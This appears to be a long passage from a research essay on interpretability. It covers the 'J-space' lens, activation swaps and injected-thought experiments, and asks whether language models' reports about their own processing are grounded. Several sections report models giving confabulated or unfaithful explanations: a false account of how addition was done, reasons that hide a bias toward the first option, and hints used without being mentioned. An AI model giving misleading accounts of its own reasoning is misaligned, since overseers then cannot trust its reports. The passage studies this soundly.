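This result is unsurprising, since Gurnee and colleagues chose the lens vectors for their effect on output. To test whether the J-space has a special role in report, they needed a representation of each concept that did not come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the difference into a J-space part, made of up to 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

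They repeated the swaps with each part separately, after rescaling every change to the same size:

| Swapped representation | Trials with the target in the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

The remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part in the original vector, so the rescaling might have favoured the J-space part. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, using a protocol from earlier work on introspection. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, then injected each part at a range of strengths. The remainder produced few reports even at strengths several times greater than the J-space part needed. When they injected a "lightning" vector, the model said "lightning" only at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought.

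### The clamping control

The remainder's small effect could itself depend on the J-space, if later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiments while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at every position and layer to their values from an unaltered run. The remainder's effect fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the injection experiment.

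Because the clamp covers every layer, the result can't show that the concept had to pass through the J-space in the middle of the network. Near the output, the lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the row of W_U that produces the score for "Rugby". Holding that coordinate fixed in the last layers would therefore keep the score from rising much, whatever route the information had taken.

A similar experiment on reasoning mostly avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as a country the model had to identify before it could answer. They built a vector for each intermediate by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it, then split the vector as before. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match the new intermediate in 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% for pure lens vectors. Swapping the remainder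 did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% with the clamp applied. This clamp covered words for the intermediate and closely related ideas, so the model could mostly still give a different answer. That makes the fall from 28% to 6% better evidence that the remainder acts through the J-space, although it concerns reasoning rather than report.

Gurnee and colleagues also found attention heads that help carry information to the model's reports. They scored each head by how strongly and faithfully it copies lens vectors from one position to another, then disabled the top 1% of heads in the J-space's middle layers. The rate at which the model reported injected concepts fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of random heads in those layers did not reduce the rate. On ordinary text, disabling the high-scoring heads changed the model's top prediction at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for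 the random heads. The high-scoring heads therefore matter much more for this kind of report than for most text prediction.

### Naming a language and writing in it

Gurnee and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on the inference from separate subsystems. They used eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For each passage, they gave the model four kinds of task that depend on the language: naming it, using it to answer another question, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. At the tokens of the question, they swapped the lens vector for the true language with that of another language.

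For a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model identified the language as French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and it gave the pre-euro currency as the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage, which it should have missed if it had been comparing that sentence with the altered label.

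Across the eight passages, the swap changed the answers about the language on nearly every trial but hardly affected the other two tasks. Yet the language's name appeared in the lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks. The name was therefore present while the model continued the text, but the continuation did not depend on it.

Eight passages is a small sample, but a contrast this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The location of the swap is a more serious limitation. The swap covered only the question, so the activations at the passage kept their original labels, and the model could have used those to continue in Spanish. The result shows that writing in Spanish does not depend on the label at the question, but it may still depend on labels earlier in the text.

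### A count that appears when the model needs it

In the line-length experiment, the information was sometimes missing from the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with correct line breaks, no numbers appeared in the lens readouts for the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of the lines, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. Numbers appeared at even more positions when they asked which letter the length begins with, although the model didn't have to output a number to answer.

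Swapping every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties changed the stated length but not the line breaks. It also changed the first letter from F to S.

The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves, because if the J-space contains almost nothing about either number, swapping the two amounts barely changes the activation. The language experiment is stronger here because the J-space did contain a label to swap, and the continuation still did not follow it. The line-length experiment does have the advantage that its swap covered every position.

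| Task | In the lens readout? | Does the answer follow the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Yes | Yes |
| Answer a question that depends on the language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue in the same language | Yes | No |
| Notice a change of language | Yes | No |
| State the line length | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of the line length | Yes | Yes |
| Break lines at the right column | No | No |

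A specialised process can therefore use information in a form that the model does not report from, even if the model can report that information when asked. For example, if a researcher applied the lens while the invented bracket model was closing brackets and found no numbers, the model might still be able to report the count, because asking for the number could bring it into the J-space.

A test involving grammar gave similar results. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that led up to an adjective, preceded by a question asking for either the next word or its part of speech. The model answered both questions correctly, but words for "adjective" appeared in the lens readouts only when the question asked for the part of speech. Because the passage was the same in both cases, the difference must have come from the question.

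The lens readouts do not show whether the length the model states comes from the count it uses to break lines, because Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what brings a number into the J-space. An experimenter could test this by altering that count in the format the model uses for line breaking, then asking the model for the length. If the stated number changed to match, the report would depend on that count.

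Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much the model's work depends on the J-space. At each position, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to say. The most extensive version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or finding answers in a text. Sonnet 4.5 also did better on school maths problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

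About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and the ablation left many of them in place. Tasks the model could still perform may have depended on the remaining vectors. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore overstates the ablation when it describes it as "deleting the J-space entirely".

### What the lens can miss

Each lens vector corresponds to a single token, but many concepts don't. "Prompt injection", a way of attacking a model through text it reads, shows up as two separate words, and a more abstract concept may not show up clearly at all. The lens also lists concepts without showing how the model relates them, so a readout with "Alice", "Bob" and "tall" would not show who is tall.

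Swaps may be especially unreliable for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the same swap, such as replacing "France" with "China", works for different questions, such as those about a country's capital, language or continent. They also tested months, animals and number words. The model gave the right answer for the new item in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for those words. If a swap of "three" for "five" failed in the bracket model, the same two explanations would be possible.

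Anthropic reasonably concludes from the French example that all the questions draw on one shared representation of the country, because separate copies would have left most of the answers unchanged. But fewer than half the swaps succeeded at normal strength, so many concepts may have copies that the lens does not reach.

The lack of readable content in the first third of the network is also ambiguous. Early layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor guide to layers so far from the output. To look for a real boundary without using the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the blend. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other, and it switched sharply between them as the proportions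 changed. Processing does seem to change at that depth, but the experiment cannot show that earlier information is unavailable for report.

A further objection is that the method is circular because it defines the J-space in terms of the model's verbal output. This is true of the basic link between lens vectors and report, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the same vectors will matter for two-step reasoning, or that a model can continue in Spanish while its label is "French". The circularity causes more trouble if researchers treat "outside the J-space" as a synonym for "unreportable". A model might state something correctly by a route that the lens misses, which researchers can test by asking the model and scoring its answer.

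The remainder of a concept vector is whatever is left after subtracting the lens vectors, not a subsystem. It may contain information from many parts of the network, so its low report rate does not show that information from any particular subsystem fails to reach the model's reports.

### A set, a stream or a workspace

Writing for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible AI consciousness and moral status, Butlin and his co-authors distinguish three claims that the experiments might support. The weakest is that the model has a privileged set of representations, which are available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that the model has a privileged stream, which is also unified, for instance because its contents compete for entry and affect the rest of the network through shared mechanisms. The strongest is that the model has a workspace in the full sense of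 the theory, which is a stream that connects specialised modules, has limited capacity, broadcasts to all the modules, and helps select what enters next.

Butlin and his co-authors find strong evidence for a privileged set but are not fully convinced that there is a stream. Earlier contents seem to shape later ones, which is some evidence for a stream. For example, as Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens readout in that order. The evidence from attention heads also suggests a shared mechanism. But they point out that the scores used to choose those heads are averages, so each head might carry only some of the J-space. They also note that lens vectors could have wide effects just because the method selects vectors that influence the output. Those vectors might still reach the output in many unrelated ways.

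How far a failed report generalises depends on whether all reportable information passes through one stream. If it does, evidence that a bracket count can't enter the stream would be evidence that the model can't report the count at all, but if there is only a set of representations with separate routes, blocking one route shows little about the others. The sole-route premise therefore requires a stream that no report can bypass.

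Dehaene and Naccache are more confident of the parallel with the brain and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see counterparts to reportability, limited capacity and broadcasting, and take the sharp switch between blended countries as a sign of something like ignition. The J-space appears able to hold up to 25 active vectors, well above the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but several vectors may express one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

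They also describe differences between the brain and a transformer. The brain sustains a thought through feedback loops, which a single forward pass lacks. A transformer can instead use attention to retrieve what it stored at any earlier position. A word that has left the J-space may therefore still be available for a later answer, so its absence at one moment is weaker evidence that the model can't access it than a similar absence from human working memory would be.

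One experiment adapts a test of conscious control in people. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and was then told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the implied concept's lens vector from the earlier J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made the model about five times as likely to say it when told to avoid it. Removing the vector from later layers made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. A model can therefore need a concept in the earlier J-space layers to avoid saying it, without needing it there to report it.

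### Replication on another model

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged the Jacobian over only 25 passages, which should be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues had found that ten worked almost as well as a thousand. Swapping lens vectors had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. Instructing the model to think about something was moderately successful at bringing it into the J-space. They also found bands of similar layers, but these were less distinct than in Claude.

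Results on questions with a hidden intermediate step were mixed. The lens worked for translation and for recognising misspelt words. Nanda also counts the word-association test as a success despite its low scores, because the team allowed only one correct answer to each item. The tests on rhyming poetry and arithmetic failed, and he thinks this may be because the team made mistakes or used a weaker model.

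For two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. This is a problem for the claim that the model uses the intermediate to find the answer. If the vectors for France and Paris both contain a general "Frenchness", replacing France with another country also partly replaces Paris, so the answer could change without a second step of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in Claude, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris.

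Despite these failures, he says his team replicated the core claims, and he is convinced that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory that the lens partly reveals. He is less sure about its exact properties and takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace. His team does not list the split between the J-space part and the remainder, the clamping control, or the tests with languages and line lengths among the experiments it replicated.

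## Checking what a model says about its own processing

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" inside Claude, the model named a different sport, so its answer depended on the state they had changed. But people also ask models about things other than the next word. A bank's customer may ask why a model turned down a loan, and a developer may ask what a model would do if nobody checked its work. A model can have the information to answer one of these questions but not another.

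A self-report can concern the content of an internal state, what the model is disposed to do, or the process that led to an answer. The invented bracket model could make all three kinds, and it could get each of them right without consulting the bracket tracker:

| Subject of the report | Example | How it could be right without access |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Four brackets are open" | The model recounts the brackets in the text |
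| Disposition | "I would write a closing bracket next" | The model knows that programs usually close their brackets |
| Process | "I subtracted the closing brackets from the opening ones" | The model repeats a method from its training text |

None of these abilities guarantees the others. A model could predict that it will write a closing bracket by computing what it would write, without any information about how the tracker works. It could also describe the tracker's method correctly without being able to report the current count, just as someone can know how a thermometer works without knowing the temperature.

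### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They trained a second network to approximate the model's computation using features, which are components that tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feeding a feature for sums that end in 5. Together these are enough to pick out 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

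The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word, and afterwards asked how it got the answer. The model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method schools teach. But when the researchers traced the one-word answer in this conversation, they found the same two pathways as before.

The researchers also found the last-digit feature active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This makes it hard to dismiss the feature as an artefact of the second network.

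The model reported the content correctly but misdescribed the process. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match the pathways it uses to add.

The mismatch is good evidence that the pathways did not determine this explanation. It is much weaker evidence that their intermediate results are unavailable, because nobody in this conversation asked the model whether the sum was near 92. The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. A teacher who asks it usually wants a method that justifies the answer, and the model's reply gives one.

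The case also shows that a model can have access to a result without having access to the step that produced it. The last-digit feature is active in tables of costs and astronomical records as well as in sums and citations, so the model uses it for many purposes. A model can use a step this widely without describing it correctly.

### Reasons that were not the causes

People also give confident but false accounts of their own processing, which psychologists call confabulation. The best-known evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants in the classic experiments explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused those choices.

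The same overview describes a close parallel in language models. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first. The models began to favour the first option, but when asked to explain their choices, they generally gave other reasons. In other experiments, researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time.

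In both the human and the machine experiments, the experimenters knew the real cause because they had arranged it. Otherwise, they could not have told a confabulated reason from a true one, since either can be plausible and accompany a correct answer. The errors were also specific to reports of reasons. A person who is wrong about why they chose something can still correctly say what they chose, so confabulated reasons are weak evidence that the person lacks access to the choice itself.

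A confabulated account can also turn out to be true. The Anthropic study of addition is public, so a later model trained on it might report that it estimates the sum and finds the last digit separately. That description could be accurate, but the model would only be repeating its training data.

### Requiring the state to cause the report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a definition that excludes such cases. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

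Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two examples from Google's Gemini models. In one, the model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Other parts of the description, such as starting with the key characteristics of elephants, might loosely correspond to something in the network. Comșa and Shanahan still reject the report, because imitation of how human writers talk explains it better than any link to the model's states.

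The other example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the model outputs that token with probability

exp(z_i / T) / (sum over j of exp(z_j / T)).

When two tokens' scores differ by 2, a model is about 55 times as likely to choose the higher-scoring token as the other at a temperature of 0.5, but less than 4 times as likely at 1.5. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high". They chose these examples to illustrate a concept and did not measure how often the model is right.

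They count this as introspection because the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the model bases its report on that style. But the temperature acts on the scores after the last layer, so the model can learn about it only from text it has already produced, which anyone else can read too. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that a different model, given the same prompt and output, can infer the temperature just as accurately. The style can also mislead, because the prompts in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) ask for either a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence, and a request for a crazy sentence can make low-temperature text look like high-temperature text.

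Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets a stricter standard in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He also requires that a report be accurate and that the state it describes cause it, a condition he calls grounding. He adds that this influence must be internal, not routed through the model's own output, and that the model must represent something about its state before reporting on it. Suppose an experimenter makes a model more likely to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word has become likely. Lindsey doesn't count this as introspection, even though the state caused the report.

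Changing the internal state, as Gurnee and colleagues did in their swaps, tests for grounding and internality together as long as the text stays the same. If x is the text, z′ is the new state, and R is the report, the effect to measure is

P(R describes z′ | x, state changed to z′) − P(R describes z′ | x, state left alone).

A model that infers its state from the text, or repeats something it learned in training, will show no effect, because the text is the same in both conditions.

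### Injected thoughts

Lindsey ran this kind of test on nine Claude models. He made vectors for words such as "bread" the same way Gurnee and colleagues later did, told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and stayed coherent.

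Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one, though a true false-positive rate of 3% would still give that result about one time in twenty. The model also had to report the injection before naming the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection by reading its own output.

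To test whether the injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not say yes more often. The vector might instead make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. Lindsey gave it another way by telling it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

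Most trials failed. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". The concept affected its output, but the model didn't report it as an injected thought. Successful reports also contained claims that Lindsey could not check, such as that a thought felt "overly intense". He treats only the detection and the concept's name as grounded.

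The later experiments by Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these reports depend mostly on the part of the vector in the J-space. This helps explain how a concept's name reaches the answer, but it does not establish what the model is detecting when it says that something is unusual.

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell which words it intended to say. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the "bread" vector at an earlier point in the conversation, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. This answer was false, since Lindsey had written the word, but it depended on the model's earlier activations, so a report can be grounded in an internal state and still be wrong about where an output came from.

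This effect was strongest in an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that different forms of introspection probably use different mechanisms, in which case success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the other.

### Noticing that something is wrong

In Lindsey's detection experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone directly altering its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual but not identified its source.

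Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and that their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. In Lindsey's study, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals similarly named "apple" and "elephant" most often when it claimed to detect a thought that nobody had injected. So "I detect a thought about apples" may combine a grounded report that something happened with a guess about what it was.

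Singh and colleagues argue that even a perfect score would not establish introspection in their sense. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of the activation vector exceeds a threshold. The report would be accurate and the state would cause it, but nothing in the system would represent the state as a state. They want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own representations.

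That is a reasonable requirement for claiming that models monitor themselves. It is stricter than we need for the question of access, because a state can be reportable even if a simple mechanism produces the report. But the gaslight result does restrict which information is reportable, since it suggests that these models can report an anomaly but have little access to whether it came from the text or from an experimenter.

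### From an injection to an answer

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce models' reports about their own processing. They gave three models, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, a text with ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of these tokens or at none, and asked each model to give the token's label or say "none". They took the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model could not work it out from its own earlier output.

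The models named the right token in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for a random choice among the ten. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials. These figures are for favourable cases, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. Injecting random directions of the same size left accuracy below chance, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change.

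A set of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the heads in each model, affects whether the model reports a position at all. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads. One or two "router" heads in a later layer help select the position. When the experimenters redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the model usually named that token instead, though the effect was weaker in the largest model.

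The researchers then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at one token, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection at another. Qwen3-4B named the router heads' token in 38.0% of trials and the gate heads' token in 2.9%, and answered "none" in about half. In another test, the router heads received outputs from a run with an injection and the gate heads received outputs from a run without one. The models often answered "none". The heads that select the location can therefore contain information about it that doesn't appear in the answer.

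Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts that they located badly. The injections changed the gate heads' keys by similar amounts in both groups, differing by 8% to 22%. But for the well-located concepts, the heads' queries were better aligned with the changes, and the part of the change that the queries picked up was 20% to 80% larger. Whether a change reaches the model's report seems to depend more on how well the queries align with it than on its size.

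According to Zou and colleagues, an earlier study by Macar and colleagues also found two stages: some features produce a "no" by default, and earlier features suppress them when there is evidence of an injection. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different methods. However, Zou and colleagues tested only one injection layer and strength per model, and neither study shows that models use the same heads to report on their ordinary processing.

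### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Researchers can also test self-reports without changing any activations, by checking whether a model's reports about itself are more accurate than an outside observer's could be. Philosophers call this kind of advantage privileged access. *Introspective Interpretability* (Li, 2026) gives a measurable definition. A model has privileged access if it explains itself better than a second model explains it, when the second model has the same training and computing resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

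Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. They concluded that models have privileged access to some facts about themselves. Comșa and Shanahan point out that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. As Singh and colleagues note, the model may also have succeeded by simulating what it would do and reading off the result. This would give it access to its dispositions, but not to the process behind its behaviour.

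Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models that had received no special training. They compared the probability each model gives to a sentence with its answer to a question such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" Suppose models A and B agree about most sentences but give different probabilities to a few. If A uses its own probabilities when it answers, its answers about those few sentences should match its own probabilities better than they match B's. They found no evidence of this closer match, even though the models were good at judging grammar.

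The two studies are compatible because Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and asked about the models' behaviour, while Song and colleagues asked questions about English that a model can answer without considering itself. The result from Song and colleagues is a strong reason not to treat a model's answers about grammar as readings of its internal probabilities, but a weaker reason to think that no question could elicit those probabilities.

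Other apparent successes may depend on cues in the text. In a 2025 experiment, Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's own activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could label the sentences as well as the model did from the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. They also trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels, which gave a direction in the activations with no obvious meaning. The model could barely predict labels based on that direction.

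They found the same problem in a test of whether models can accurately report how strongly they hold a belief when the prompt contradicts it, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" predicted one measure of belief in Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model itself. This shows that the text contains enough information to do the task, but it doesn't show that the model used that information. The classifier also learned from up to 450 examples, while the model was given only 30.

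### Training models to explain themselves

Fine-tuning can improve self-reports. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to detect thoughts injected at a single token. Its accuracy rose from 0.4% to 85% on cases held out from training.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different factors in a decision. According to Singh and colleagues, the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what people usually care about. Plunkett and colleagues also report that training models to describe the processes behind their answers improves the descriptions. But they acknowledge that the models may be recalling stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring the decision as they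 make it.

Li and colleagues trained models to predict the results of interpretability experiments on themselves. According to Li's later essay, models had privileged access for three types of explanation, and their advantage over other models was greatest with few training examples. She expects this because a model can explain itself using representations it already has, while another model must first learn to translate them. She also warns that some explanations are too easy to guess to be informative. Anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can learn to say so without examining its processing.

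All these results leave open what the training changed. It may have let an existing state influence the model's reports, or it may have taught the model a theory of itself that happens to fit, much as a person might learn from a psychologist that they favour the first option on a list. Li raises the further possibility that training a model to explain itself changes its behaviour, so that the explanation becomes true because the processing has changed to match it. She regards this as a benefit.

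A study of ordinary training gives some support to the idea of a new route. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. They repeated the test at different stages of the model's training:

| Stage of training | Probe identifies the sentence | Model identifies the sentence |
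|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was decodable long before the model could report it. Even before any training, a probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, because attention with random weights carries traces of the injection to later tokens. The training may therefore have trained the model to use an existing trace. But Rubin and colleagues point out that the model need not rely on the same features as the probe, so it may have developed a new trace. The result also depended heavily on the injection layer. When they moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

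To tell a route from a theory, an experimenter needs to change the process without changing anything in the text that would reveal the difference. Imagine a model that recommends flats by scoring them as

score = 3 × affordability + 1 × light.

Suppose a model is choosing between two flats. Flat A scores 8 for affordability and 7 for light, and flat B scores 4 and 5. The model gives affordability a weight of 3 and light a weight of 1, so it prefers A by 31 to 17. An experimenter then alters the model's activations to raise the weight of light to 3. The model still prefers A, now by 45 to 27, and the experimenter asks it how much light mattered.

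| Experiment | Route to the current weight | Stored theory | Inference from past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the weight inside the model but keep the visible choice the same | Report changes | Report stays the same | Report stays the same |
| Keep the weight but show the model past choices that favour light | Report stays the same | Report stays the same | Report changes |

Fine-tuning the model to use a new weight, without training it on new reports, would be a weaker test. If the report changed, the fine-tuning might have updated the model's theory along with its choices.

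Even if the report follows the altered activations, it may depend on something that usually accompanies the weight. For example, light might have had a high weight in training only when affordability had a low one, so the model learned to report the weight on light from the weight on affordability. Altering only the weight on light would expose this, because the report would stay the same. According to Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that accurate reports of an internal signal can depend on correlated information, and that training on examples in which experimenters alter the signal reduces that dependence.

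The experimenter should also make the same alteration in a copy of the model saved before it was trained to explain itself. If the alteration changes that copy's preferences in the same way, the state existed before the training. If it affects only the trained model, the training probably created the state that the model reports.

The same approach would work for addition. Suppose researchers train a model to describe its two pathways, and it says that 6 and 9 gave it a last digit of 5. They could replace the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, write "95" in the model's reply themselves, and ask what last digit the pathway produced. A model that can access the pathway should answer 8, even though the text shows 95, while one that has only learned the theory should still answer 5.

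## Separating inability to report from failure to elicit a report

A model can fail a test like this one even though it can report the state in question. It may misread the question, need a few written steps before it can answer, or have learned in training to say that it knows nothing about its own workings. A model's failure to say X therefore supports only the claim that it cannot say X under the conditions tested. These conditions include the wording of the question, the number of attempts, whether the model could write out its reasoning, and whether anyone trained it to answer.

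### Sixty failures

Suppose researchers give the bracket model 60 different texts and ask how many brackets are open at the end of each. The model has to answer at once, and every time it replies that it can't tell. Let p be the rate at which it would answer correctly under these conditions. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no correct answers is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

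(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

So the model might still answer correctly up to about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. To lower the bound to 1%, the researchers would need 299 trials without a correct answer.

Sixty trials provide much less evidence if they resemble one another. Suppose the researchers used six texts and asked about each one ten times. If the model nearly always responds to a given text the same way, the sixty trials provide little more evidence than six would, and the bound for six trials is 39%.

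Guessing also loosens the bound. Suppose the researchers offer four options and the model picks the right one 15 times out of 60, the number expected by chance. A true success rate of 36% would still produce a score that low about one time in twenty. If the model reports the count correctly for a fraction a of the texts and picks at random on the rest, its success rate is a + (1 − a)/4, so a could be as high as 15%.

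With four options, a score of zero would be stranger. If there are 15 texts for each count, a model that always outputs "two" is right 15 times, and a model that picks at random has about one chance in 31 million of being wrong every time. A model that gets all 60 wrong must therefore be using the count somehow.

The 5% bound applies only to immediate answers to that question. The same model might get 57 of the 60 right when it can write out a running tally, and this would not contradict the bound.

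### Grades of elicitation

The conditions below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. A stronger condition removes more of the reasons a model might fail to state information it has, but it usually also adds ways to succeed without prior access to that information.

| Condition | Obstacle it can remove | Other explanations for a success |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | The wording confused the model | The new wording hints at the answer |
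| Repeated sampling | The right answer is possible but unlikely | A lucky guess |
| Multiple choice | The model can recognise the answer but not produce it | Guessing or elimination |
| Written reasoning | One forward pass is too short | The model works out the answer afresh |
| Examples in the prompt | The model misunderstood the task | The model follows a pattern in the examples |
| Fine-tuning | The model has a habit of not answering | The training taught the answer or built a new route to it |

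Rewording a question matters most when it reverses the question's direction. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the strongest had stored over 95% of them. The remaining errors were mostly failures of recall, concentrated on rare facts and reversed questions.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that written reasoning let models correctly answer simple factual questions that were otherwise practically out of reach, even though such questions have no steps to work through. One cause is that the extra tokens give the model more computation, whatever their content. The other is that writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. This can also backfire, because a model that invents facts along the way is more likely to end with an invented answer.

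Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall what they know. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding a short cue to the prompt raised one model's recall by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of trivia questions, and training models with reinforcement learning also helped them retrieve more of their stored knowledge. A model that fails to recall something with reasoning switched on might therefore still succeed if it reasoned better.

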